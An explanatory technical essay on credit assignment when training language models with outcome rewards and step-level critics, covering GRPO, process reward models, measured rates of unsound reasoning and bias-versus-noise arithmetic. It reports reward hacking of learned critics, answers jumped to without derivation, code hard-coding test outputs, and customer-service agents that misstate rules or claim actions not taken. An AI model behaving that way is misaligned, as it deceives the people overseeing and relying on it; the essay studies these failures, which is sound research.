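# Do step-level critics remove incidental reinforcement or move it onto the critic's errors?

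## What incidental reinforcement is and what a step-level critic is meant to do

Incidental reinforcement happens when training makes a behaviour more likely because it was present when a reward arrived, although it did nothing to earn the reward. It is one form of credit assignment, an old problem in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A success usually follows many decisions, only some of which mattered, and the problem is how to divide the credit among them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this problem, and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies his description to language models.

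Language models write text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and developers now train them heavily on maths and programming problems whose results a program can check. The model in training is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. It writes one complete attempt at a problem, called a rollout, and receives an outcome reward, typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. That single reward covers the whole rollout, which can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), reports that a rollout on a hard competition problem can run past 30,000 tokens, and that the average in one reported set-up for software repair was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The survey covers 56 methods, all from January 2024 or later, for assigning credit to smaller parts of a rollout.

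Many of those methods use a step-level critic, which is any model or procedure that scores individual steps for use in training. The best-known kind is the process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each reasoning step.

### From one right answer to one number

Take an easy problem. In one school 16 of the 64 pupils cycle; a second school has 40 pupils and the same share of cyclists; how many cycle there? A small model writes:

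1. The share in the first school is 16/64.
2. Cycling is a popular way to get to school, so let us think about this carefully.
3. Cancelling the 6 above and the 6 below gives 1/4.
4. A quarter of 40 is 10, so the answer is 10.

The answer is right, and the outcome reward is 1. What training does with that 1 depends on the method. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO instead samples several rollouts of the same problem and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, meaning how much better it did than the baseline, is

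$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the cycling problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58.

In its basic form, GRPO then gives that number to every token of the rollout. A positive advantage pushes each token's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing one token's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of itself, but neither depends on what a token contributed. The fraction 16/64, the remark about cycling and the cancelled sixes all receive +1.73. In a failed rollout, every token receives the same negative advantage, so a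 correct step followed by a later mistake is also pushed down, as Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *InT*.

The push is larger when success is rarer. If seven of the eight attempts had succeeded, each of the seven would have received only +0.38. If all eight succeed, or all fail, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. So the strongest positive pushes come from problems the policy seldom solves, which are plausibly also the problems where a successful solution is most likely to be lucky or unsound.

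### Steps that helped, idle steps and working shortcuts

One could measure each step's contribution by stopping the solution after every step, letting the policy finish from there many times, and counting how often it reaches 10. The frequencies in the table are invented but plausible.

| Step | Chance of a right answer, before and after | Change | GRPO advantage | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Share is 16/64 | 0.25 → 0.40 | +0.15 | +1.73 | yes |
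| 2. Remark about cycling | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0 | +1.73 | yes |
| 3. Cancel the sixes | 0.40 → 0.95 | +0.55 | +1.73 | no |
| 4. A quarter of 40 is 10 | 0.95 → 1.00 | +0.05 | +1.73 | yes |

In the notation of Zhang's survey, the chance before a step is the state value $V(s)$, the chance after it is the action value $Q(s,a)$, and the change, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage of that step. The four changes add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.25. This is also the numerator of the GRPO formula. GRPO therefore uses the correct total, but it gives every step the whole amount, rescaled, instead of splitting it among the steps.

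Steps 1 and 4 helped, so reinforcing them is fine. Step 2 is an idle step, meaning that it left the chance of a correct final answer unchanged. Idle steps are common. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the causal effect of single reasoning steps on a model's answer and reports that only a small subset has much influence, while many are "decorative" (the measure is approximate and may miss some causal routes). An idle step can even be wrong. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks about |x|, so the error doesn't affect the final answer.

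The push on an idle step depends partly on luck. If all eight rollouts had contained the remark about cycling, two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58 would have cancelled. If it had appeared in both successes and only three of the failures, a net push of +1.73 would have remained, even though the remark contributed to neither success. A wrong turn that the policy later corrects is a worse case, because it lowered the chance of success but is still reinforced when the rollout succeeds.

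Step 3, unlike the idle step, is a working shortcut, meaning an unsound step that raises the chance of a right final answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid arithmetic, but it gives the correct value, 1/4, and the policy rarely goes wrong from there. By the table's figures, this step contributed most to the reward. So only the reinforcement of the idle step is incidental in the strict sense. A method that assigned credit for the outcome perfectly would stop reinforcing the remark about cycling and give most of the credit to step 3.

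Some shortcuts will not last under outcome training. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, and on a varied set of problems this trick should give wrong answers more often than right ones. Jumping to a remembered answer is more durable. Mang and colleagues had annotators examine right-answer solutions from a four-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. Some contained what they call a Miracle Step, where the correct expression suddenly appears after reasoning that does not lead to it. They then made the model answer with no reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% of the problems where the model had reached the right answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning. Because 64 guesses is a lot and 63% is also high, the test does not prove that the model was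 recalling memorised answers. It does show that the model could often produce the correct answer among its guesses without deriving it, and rewarding only the final answer does not discourage that shortcut.

### Two questions a critic may answer

A step-level critic scores each step instead of giving the whole rollout one score. In the version DeepSeek tried in *DeepSeekMath*, a process reward model (PRM) scores every step, and the training code normalises the scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the end of its own step to the end of the solution. Tokens in one rollout can then have different advantages, even of opposite sign. Whether this is an improvement depends on which of two things the scores mean.

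A step's score may measure whether the step raised the chance of success or whether the step is sound. In the first large comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, and another to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two more sharply, using "process reward model" (PRM) only for a model that judges whether the current step is correct and "value model" for one that predicts future success.

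The two questions have much the same answer for steps 1 and 4 but opposite answers for step 3, so what the critic can do depends on which question the developer picks. Scores that measured changes in the chance of success exactly would leave the goal of training unchanged. The policy that gets the most right answers would still be the best policy, and training would only waste less effort on steps like the remark about cycling. It would not discourage the cancelled sixes. Scores for soundness discourage them by changing the goal, because a policy that cancels digits now ranks below one that divides by 16 even when both arrive at 10. A developer building a maths tutor may want that, but the policy can then raise its reward by getting higher scores from the critic as well as by getting answers right.

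In practice, a critic trained only on final answers can also learn to recognise correct steps. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained to predict whether the final answer was right agreed more with human labels for correct steps (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold in other domains. It can also be unclear what counts as a sound step. In one of their examples, a model writes that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly multiplies 6 by 2. The step counts as an error because the sentence is nonsense. A critic that judges soundness may also do little about steps that are correct but make no progress. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had annotators label such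 steps "neutral", and the PRM ranked solutions best when neutral steps counted as good ones. Early in the labelling, the team saw solutions get stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress.

Either kind of score is normally an estimate, so training also reinforces whatever the score wrongly rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM is a learned judge, so it brings back, at each step, the vulnerability to gaming that checkable answers had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) grants that PRMs improve credit assignment but warns that a policy optimised directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors. Both papers argue for their own alternatives, but the concern applies to both kinds of score, since a critic that overrates confident phrasing will reinforce it whether the critic was built to predict success or to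 judge soundness.

### Why opinion divided

The early results were encouraging. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that a model trained only on final answers made about as many final-answer errors as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But 19.8% of its correct answers rested on a wrong step, against 11.4% for the imitating model, according to rather noisy human ratings. Feedback on the process, or a reward model that imitated that feedback, reduced these errors. Six months later Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a PRM on about 800,000 human labels for single steps and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. Its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems, well ahead of picks by a model trained on outcomes alone. They attributed the gain to easier credit assignment. They also hoped process supervision would improve safety,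 since it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed instead of relying on outcomes as a proxy for it. But they used the PRM only to rank solutions from a fixed model and never trained a policy against it, so the model had no chance to adapt to the PRM's mistakes.

DeepSeek did train against a process reward model (PRM), and its published views changed within a year. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step scores beat GRPO with outcome scores. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported training a model with simple rules that checked answers and format, which raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it listed PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts". It gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned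 PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good for ranking finished answers and guiding search, and said its failures did not show that the approach could not work. Its assessment was a single paragraph based on development experience, and was influential largely because the model it accompanied was so good. Cheng and colleagues set out to challenge it, and blamed the usual way of adding up step scores more than the PRM itself.

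Whether to add a step-level critic to a particular training run depends on whether it will remove credit from steps that didn't earn it, or whether the policy will instead learn to take steps that the critic mistakenly rewards.

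## Measuring how often outcome rewards reinforce the wrong steps

Before adding a critic, a developer can measure, without any training, how much of the outcome reward goes to wrong steps. The developer samples rollouts from the policy that training will start from, using the training problems and settings, and a program splits each rollout into steps at headings or line breaks. A judge, usually another language model, marks each step as correct or wrong. The developer then counts the wrong steps in rollouts with right final answers, which outcome training reinforces, and the correct steps in rollouts with wrong final answers, which it discourages. Finally, people mark a sample of the same steps to check the judge. The sample has to include steps the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged ones would not show which errors it missed.

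### A thousand solutions, step by step

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* before testing their own training method. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in the mode that skips long deliberation. The problems came from DAPO, a maths training set. A language model judged each step, and the published counts cover 997 of the solutions.

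| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | all correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | at least one wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong | all correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | at least one wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

The right-answer solutions contain 1,928 steps (1,012 + 566 + 350), of which 350 (18.2%) are wrong. The wrong-answer solutions contain 3,252 steps, of which 1,622 (101 + 1,521, or 49.9%) are correct. If every step in a solution received the same reward, nearly one wrong step would therefore be rewarded for every four correct ones, and about half of the penalised steps would be correct. The problem looks worse when counted by solution, since half of the right-answer solutions contain at least one wrong step.

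The 49.9% figure is less worrying than it looks. Correct steps aren't always useful, and many solutions start by just restating the problem. Such steps appear in both successful and failed solutions, so rewards from the successes cancel much of the penalty.

### What the judge's own errors do to the figures

Both percentages depend on the step judge, and the paper reports no human check of it. It does report one for a different judge, which scored solutions against marking checklists during training and agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items. The step judge saw the problem, the true answer, the earlier steps and the step in question, and it was told to assume that the earlier steps were correct. This keeps one early mistake from making every later step count as wrong, but it also means that correct arithmetic on a wrong number counts as a correct step. The 1,622 therefore probably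 include a good deal of correct work on wrong results. Seeing the true answer may help the judge catch errors, but it could also make the judge more likely to accept any step that reaches that answer, including a jump to a remembered result.

The 18 wrong-answer solutions with no wrong step are also a reason for caution, since a solution whose steps are all correct should reach the right answer. Either the judge missed an error, the solution stopped early, or the program misread the answer.

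A little algebra shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the correct steps and misses a fraction $m$ of the wrong ones. If the true share of wrong steps is $p$, the judge will report

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

If the judge's false-alarm and miss rates are both 10%, a reported 18.2% corresponds to a true share of 10.2%. The 49.9% would barely move, because false alarms and misses nearly cancel when correct and wrong steps are about equally common. The 18.2%, which is the figure that bears on incidental reinforcement, is therefore more sensitive to judge errors. The judge's error rates may also differ between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions, so people should check a sample of each.

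Counting whole solutions magnifies the effect of false alarms, because one flagged step marks the entire solution as flawed. The right-answer solutions in the table average five steps. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, would mark about 23% of fully correct five-step solutions as flawed.

Mang and colleagues did check their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated whole solutions. On 859 right-answer solutions from two versions of a small model, its ratings matched those of human experts 88.1% of the time. The paper reports a precision of 98.1%, but that figure covers only the solutions the judge accepted as sound. When it flagged a solution as unsound, experts agreed only 76% of the time. It missed 9 of the 304 solutions that the experts rejected and wrongly flagged 93 of the 555 that they accepted, so it put the share of unsound solutions at 45%, compared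 with the experts' 35%. Those counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's comment that the judge makes very few spurious accusations. If Xie and colleagues' judge made errors on whole solutions at the same rates, their figure of one half would drop to about 41%.

### How unsound reasoning reaches right answers

Human annotators were counting right answers reached by unsound reasoning well before language models took over the job. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues reported reasoning errors in 3.4% of their best system's right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work. Their system used a reward model to choose among many sampled solutions, so 3.4% is not the error rate for the policy alone.

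The rates are higher on harder problems. Mang and colleagues drew four solutions to each of 170 competition-style problems from a model trained on outcome rewards. In the check of the judge, experts rejected 152 (38%) of this model's 403 solutions with right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed categories of error, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics classified the solutions and could add their own categories. The team sorted the faults into six types.

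| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and luckily it is not | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
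| Outcome irrelevance | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A solution can have several of these faults. The most common type includes lapses that some teachers would let pass, so the overall rate depends on how strict the grader is. A developer comparing two policies should choose one grading standard in advance.

Miracle steps interested the team most because they suggest that the model already had the answer. In the probe described earlier, which asked for answers without reasoning, the model's 64 candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of all problems, depending on the test set. Blind guessing can't explain rates this high, since answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

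The paper also considers easy problems and rules of thumb as explanations, and concludes that memorisation from earlier training is a likely contributor, though the evidence is only correlational. Informed guessing deserves more weight than the paper gives it. For a problem whose answer is 540, the paper lists 13 of the model's candidates, and 11 of them are multiples of 12, which suggests that the model had narrowed down what kind of number to expect. The probe's gap between miracle steps (83%) and other unsound solutions (63%) is also uncertain, since the sample contained only 21 miracle steps. The exact mechanism matters little for a decision about a critic, though, because a remembered answer and a well-informed guess both earn the outcome reward without a derivation.

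Stronger models had the same fault, at least on problems chosen to elicit it. The team collected 32 questions that its small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 then attempted each question once, and human annotators checked their reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (the totals are presumably the questions that each model got right). On one geometry question, every model overlooked that four points on a line could be in more than one order. These rates can't be applied to ordinary problems because of how the team chose the questions. The rate for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether a step was unsound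 or merely missing.

### Rates during training and in agents

Training on outcomes alone may not weed out unsound reasoning, even though sound methods should succeed more often. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model Qwen3-32B as a judge and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of right-answer rollouts from three open models of very different sizes. They then trained one seven-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right-answer rollouts stayed at about 30%, so flawed solutions that earned the full reward became more frequent.

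These figures also depend on the choice of judge. On a set of solutions with known labels, Qwen3-32B flagged about 7% more solutions than were actually flawed. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, flagged about 41% more, and Ding and colleagues noticed that weaker judges tended to flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. If these rates of over-flagging held in training, the smaller judge would have put the flawed share at about 40% instead of 30%.

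The answer format also matters. The team read 20 solutions with correct answers from each test, all written by a larger model trained on outcome rewards. They found unreliable reasoning in 4 on the 2024 AIME, 1 on the 2025 AIME and 10 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The samples are small, but it makes sense that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer more often when there are only a few options.

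Ding and colleagues also grouped problems by how often a model solved them, and found that flawed successes were most common on the problems it seldom solved. GRPO gives its largest positive advantages to successes on these problems. The 18.2% figure counts all steps equally, so it probably understates the share of reinforcement that goes to wrong steps. A better measure would weight each step by its number of tokens times the advantage of its rollout. This would also exclude groups in which every rollout succeeded, since their advantages are zero.

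The reported rates are higher still for agents, meaning models that act through tools over many turns. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench, where a model handles customer service for an airline or a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking the company's rules, misstating them to the customer or claiming to have done something the agent had not done. GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models under test. Each run had to pass six separate checks, so false alarms could add up as they do over the steps of a maths solution. The benchmark also had faults, including successes that its simulated customers caused by accident. The study did not train any models, but it indicates what an outcome reward taken from such a benchmark would reinforce.

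*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of scoring the individual turns of a question-answering search agent. Twelve people rated the actions in 20 runs. Scoring each turn by the outcome of its whole run agreed with those ratings less than any other method tried, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 80% agreement. The sample is small, but the result fits the counts from mathematics. In programming, the counterpart of a miracle step would be code that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. Mang and colleagues mention this case but did not measure it.

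### Separating idle steps from working shortcuts

None of these counts shows whether a wrong step helped earn the reward. Suppose two policies each have 18.2% wrong steps in their right-answer solutions, but the first makes harmless slips while the second jumps to remembered answers. Better credit assignment would help with the slips but not with the jumps, so the count would be a good reason to add a critic that predicts success for the first policy, but a poor reason to add one for the second.

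The six error types hint at how many of the faulty steps were idle. Outcome irrelevance is idle by its description, and it accounts for 15 of the 131 faults in the table. In the other types, the unsound step seems to have helped the model reach its answer, which would make most of the faults working shortcuts. But this is only a reading of the categories, and one solution can contain both kinds of step. In a solution with a miracle step, for example, the confused working may be idle while the jump leads to the rewarded answer.

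Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured idleness directly, but only for the reasoning as a whole. They cut a model's reasoning short at each token and made the model answer at once. They compared the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning, and averaged the differences over all the cuts. A score near zero means that cutting the reasoning short hardly changes the answer. After outcome-only training of a three-billion-parameter model, the score was below 0.1 on 18 of 40 reasoning tasks, and on 19 tasks it had fallen during training. Where the scores were low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, which supports the view that the reasoning was largely idle. But the score does not show which steps were idle. It would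 also be low if the first line settled the answer and the rest was padding.

A developer can classify a single step using the resampling from the cycling example. The policy finishes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and the developer compares the two success rates. If the rates are equal, the step is idle, like the remark about cycling. If the rate rises, the step helped. A step that helped but that a judge of soundness rejects is a working shortcut, like the cancelled sixes. If a wrong step lowers the rate and the rollout still succeeds, the policy repaired the mistake later.

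Several details affect the result:

- The continuations must come from the policy in training, at its current stage, because a step that helps a weak policy may make no difference to a stronger one.
- The original ending should not count among the continuations. The developer picked that rollout because it succeeded, so including it would flatter every step.
- To find out whether a trick pays in general, the developer has to test it in failed rollouts too. Cancelling digits looks excellent in a sample made up only of right answers.
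- Small differences take many continuations to detect, which makes the test better suited to a sample of steps than to every step in training.

A necessary step can also have a difference close to zero. If the policy almost always begins by writing 16/64, resampling from before that step will nearly always produce it again, so the difference will be close to zero even though the solution depends on the step. This is the right result for training, since a step that the policy already takes needs no further reinforcement. "Idle" here therefore means only that a step was no better than what the policy would otherwise have done.

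The search-agent study by Zhang and colleagues came close to this test. The team ran the agent forward ten times from each action and scored the action by the average result. But they did not subtract the success rate from before the action, so a redundant search in an almost finished run would still score well.

An agent's step can be idle and still do harm, because the resampling test detects only effects on the reward. Suppose a customer-service agent misstates the refund policy and then makes the correct change to the booking. If the reward depends only on the state of the database, the false statement does not change the chance of success, so the test will class it as idle. Perfect credit assignment would stop reinforcing the statement but would not discourage it. A developer who wants the agent to stop misleading customers has to make accuracy part of the reward.

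## Weighing random credit errors against a critic's systematic errors

Outcome training raises the probability of a step that doesn't affect the result in some updates and lowers it in others, depending on which rollouts happened to contain the step. A critic that overrates the step raises its probability every time. The random changes are usually larger, but they partly cancel, while the critic's add up. Over a long run, a critic with small errors can therefore leave the policy with a stronger bad habit than outcome rewards would.

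### How a small bias overtakes a larger noise

Suppose each rollout either contains some behaviour, such as the remark about cycling, or does not. The policy includes it with probability $p$, and one adjustable number $z$ (the logit) sets that probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The policy-gradient method, on which GRPO builds, changes $z$ in proportion to the average of $A_i(b_i - p)$ over $N$ rollouts. Here $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the rollout contains the behaviour and 0 if not. The expected value of this average is

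$$p(1-p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{present}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{absent}]\bigr).$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this expression for right and wrong solutions, but it holds for any feature that a rollout either has or lacks.

An idle behaviour does not change the chance of success, so the average advantage is the same with and without it, and the expected update is zero. Individual updates still vary because of sampling noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the advantages. If a critic adds $\varepsilon$ to the advantage whenever the behaviour is present, the two averages differ by $\varepsilon$ and the expected update becomes $p(1-p)\varepsilon$ at every step.

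With $p = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 64 independent rollouts per update, the noise is about 0.031 per update. A critic that overrates the behaviour by 0.05, or five percentage points of success, adds a bias of 0.0125 per update, and one that overrates it by 0.01 adds 0.0025. But bias accumulates linearly with the number of updates, while noise accumulates only with its square root. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed, so dividing by it, as GRPO does, would double both the noise and the bias.

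| Updates | Typical accumulated noise | Accumulated bias, ε = 0.01 | Accumulated bias, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The bias overtakes the noise after

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

updates, which is about 6 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and about 156 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Larger batches don't help. With 1,024 rollouts per update, the smaller bias would overtake the noise after about 10 updates, because the noise shrinks and the bias stays the same.

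The calculation unrealistically holds $p$ fixed and follows a single behaviour. As the bias makes the behaviour more common, $p(1-p)$ changes. A behaviour that starts in 1% of rollouts gets a much weaker push, so a bias of 0.05 needs about 158 updates to overtake the noise instead of 6, but the push grows as the behaviour spreads. Noise can also do lasting damage, because nothing pulls an idle habit back after a run of lucky updates. The habit can become common by chance, as a neutral gene variant can in a small population. Two training runs with different random seeds should therefore end up with different idle habits, whereas a biased critic should produce the same habit in both.

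A critic's errors can also be random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if its probability depends only on the true verdict, and as systematic if it also depends on the question or the response. For a checker of whole solutions with random errors, Rad and colleagues show that the difference in average advantage between right and wrong solutions is proportional to $J$, the share of right solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones has $J = 0.7$. In their model, the errors slow training but don't stop it from reaching full accuracy as long as $J$ is above zero. When $J$ is below zero, training makes the policy worse.

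Real training runs stop earlier, and reward errors harm them more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly rewards for whole solutions. In one study, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped.

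A trained critic normally gives the same text the same score, so its errors are systematic by Egashira and colleagues' definition. These errors average out like noise only if they don't correlate with any feature the policy can learn to reproduce.

### Outcome rewards can drift too

The expected update for an idle behaviour is exactly zero only when training uses plain policy gradients and the behaviour has its own logit. Real training differs from this in several ways.

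Many implementations divide each rollout's contribution by its length. Suppose the policy will fail a problem whether it stops at 500 tokens or rambles on to 1,000. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is about 0.0012 for the short failure and 0.0006 for the long one, so training steadily favours rambling. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias in GRPO and suggests that it may partly explain why responses kept getting longer when DeepSeek trained a model on rule-based rewards alone. The effect reverses for successes, and *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on right answers favours shorter responses. A small change to the formula fixes the bias, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when responses grow while accuracy stays flat. Developers should make that change before blaming padding on credit assignment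 and adding a critic to remove it.

A style can also spread because it is already common. Rad and colleagues analyse a model in which each style of solution has its own logit. As long as some rollouts still fail, the most frequent correct style is reinforced the most and eventually displaces the other correct styles. If most correct solutions happen to include the remark about cycling, the remark spreads even though it contributes nothing. In a real network, behaviours also share weights, so an update that makes a useful step more likely may also make an idle one more likely.

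GRPO's clipping rule also has a systematic effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards decided by a coin toss and proves that the average advantage is then zero, but that clipping still makes the policy's outputs less varied. Researchers disagree about how much this affects accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but other model families gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute the gains to clipping, while others suspect that the model had memorised test problems. Chen and colleagues found gains in other families too, and argue that clipping by itself provides no useful learning signal.

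So the alternative to a biased critic is rarely pure noise. Still, the drifts from length and clipping come from a known formula that a developer can inspect, while a critic's biases are spread over a large network and can depend on almost any feature of the text.

### Which step scores keep the goal unchanged

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether training needs step rewards at all. They start from recorded rollouts that carry only a total reward. They then fit a model that gives every step a reward, choosing the values so that each rollout's steps add up to its recorded total as nearly as possible. Leaving out a term for the complexity of the model, the error when this model evaluates a policy is at most proportional to

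$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded rollouts, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy might take some step more often than the recordings do. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same intermediate state. Errors before and after that state may cancel in one rollout, but they will not keep cancelling when other rollouts reach the state by other routes.

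So outcome rewards contain enough information in principle, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step supervision probably comes from limitations of current algorithms. This conclusion is weaker for language models. Under their bound, the data requirement can grow with the cube of the number of steps, so solutions ten times as long might need a thousand times as many rollouts. More seriously, when each token counts as an action, the state is the entire text so far, and two rollouts that diverge never reach the same state again. They acknowledge that $C$ then measures how well the recorded data cover whole rollouts, and that it can be exponentially larger. Their guarantee also applies only to learning from recorded data, not to a policy that keeps generating new rollouts.

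The theorem also assumes that the true step rewards add up to the outcome reward. If a developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, final-answer rewards are not enough, however many are collected, because they do not measure whether the reasoning is sound.

They also prove that the advantage function of any fixed policy makes a good step reward. For text, this follows from the cycling example, where the step advantages added up to the final reward minus the starting chance of success. Every rollout that ends in 10 therefore totals 0.75 and every other rollout totals −0.25, whatever steps it contains, so these step rewards don't change the ranking of policies. The fixed policy can differ from the one being trained, but the choice affects how the total is split between steps.

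Rewarding the chance of success after each step, instead of the change in that chance, can alter how policies rank. Jia and colleagues call this widely used approach theoretically incorrect. They construct a task in which the policy that maximises such scores falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. In the cycling example, the chances after the four steps are 0.40, 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00, which add up to 2.75. Repeating the idle remark after the third step would add another 0.95, so a policy could collect reward by padding. The repeated remark would earn nothing if scores were based on the change.

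Neither kind of score discourages a working shortcut such as cancelling the sixes, and here a developer wants a systematic push. A critic that judged soundness and gave dividing by 16 a score 0.05 higher would move the policy towards that valid method. The same arithmetic lets an error of 0.05 spread an idle remark.

### Paying for lower variance with some bias

A critic that predicts success can make training less noisy, and reinforcement learning has a standard dial for deciding how far to rely on it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed the method for simulated walking robots. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's estimate of the chance of success before step $t$, and $r_t$ the reward that arrives at that step. Without discounting of later rewards, the estimated advantage of the step is

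$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's later estimates cancel, and the step's advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. This gives an unbiased update however wrong the critic is, but a noisy one, because everything that happens later in the rollout affects it. At $\lambda = 0$ only the critic's estimate of the immediate change counts. That removes most of the noise and keeps the critic's errors in full. Schulman and colleagues considered bias the worse of the two problems, since even unlimited data would not remove it.

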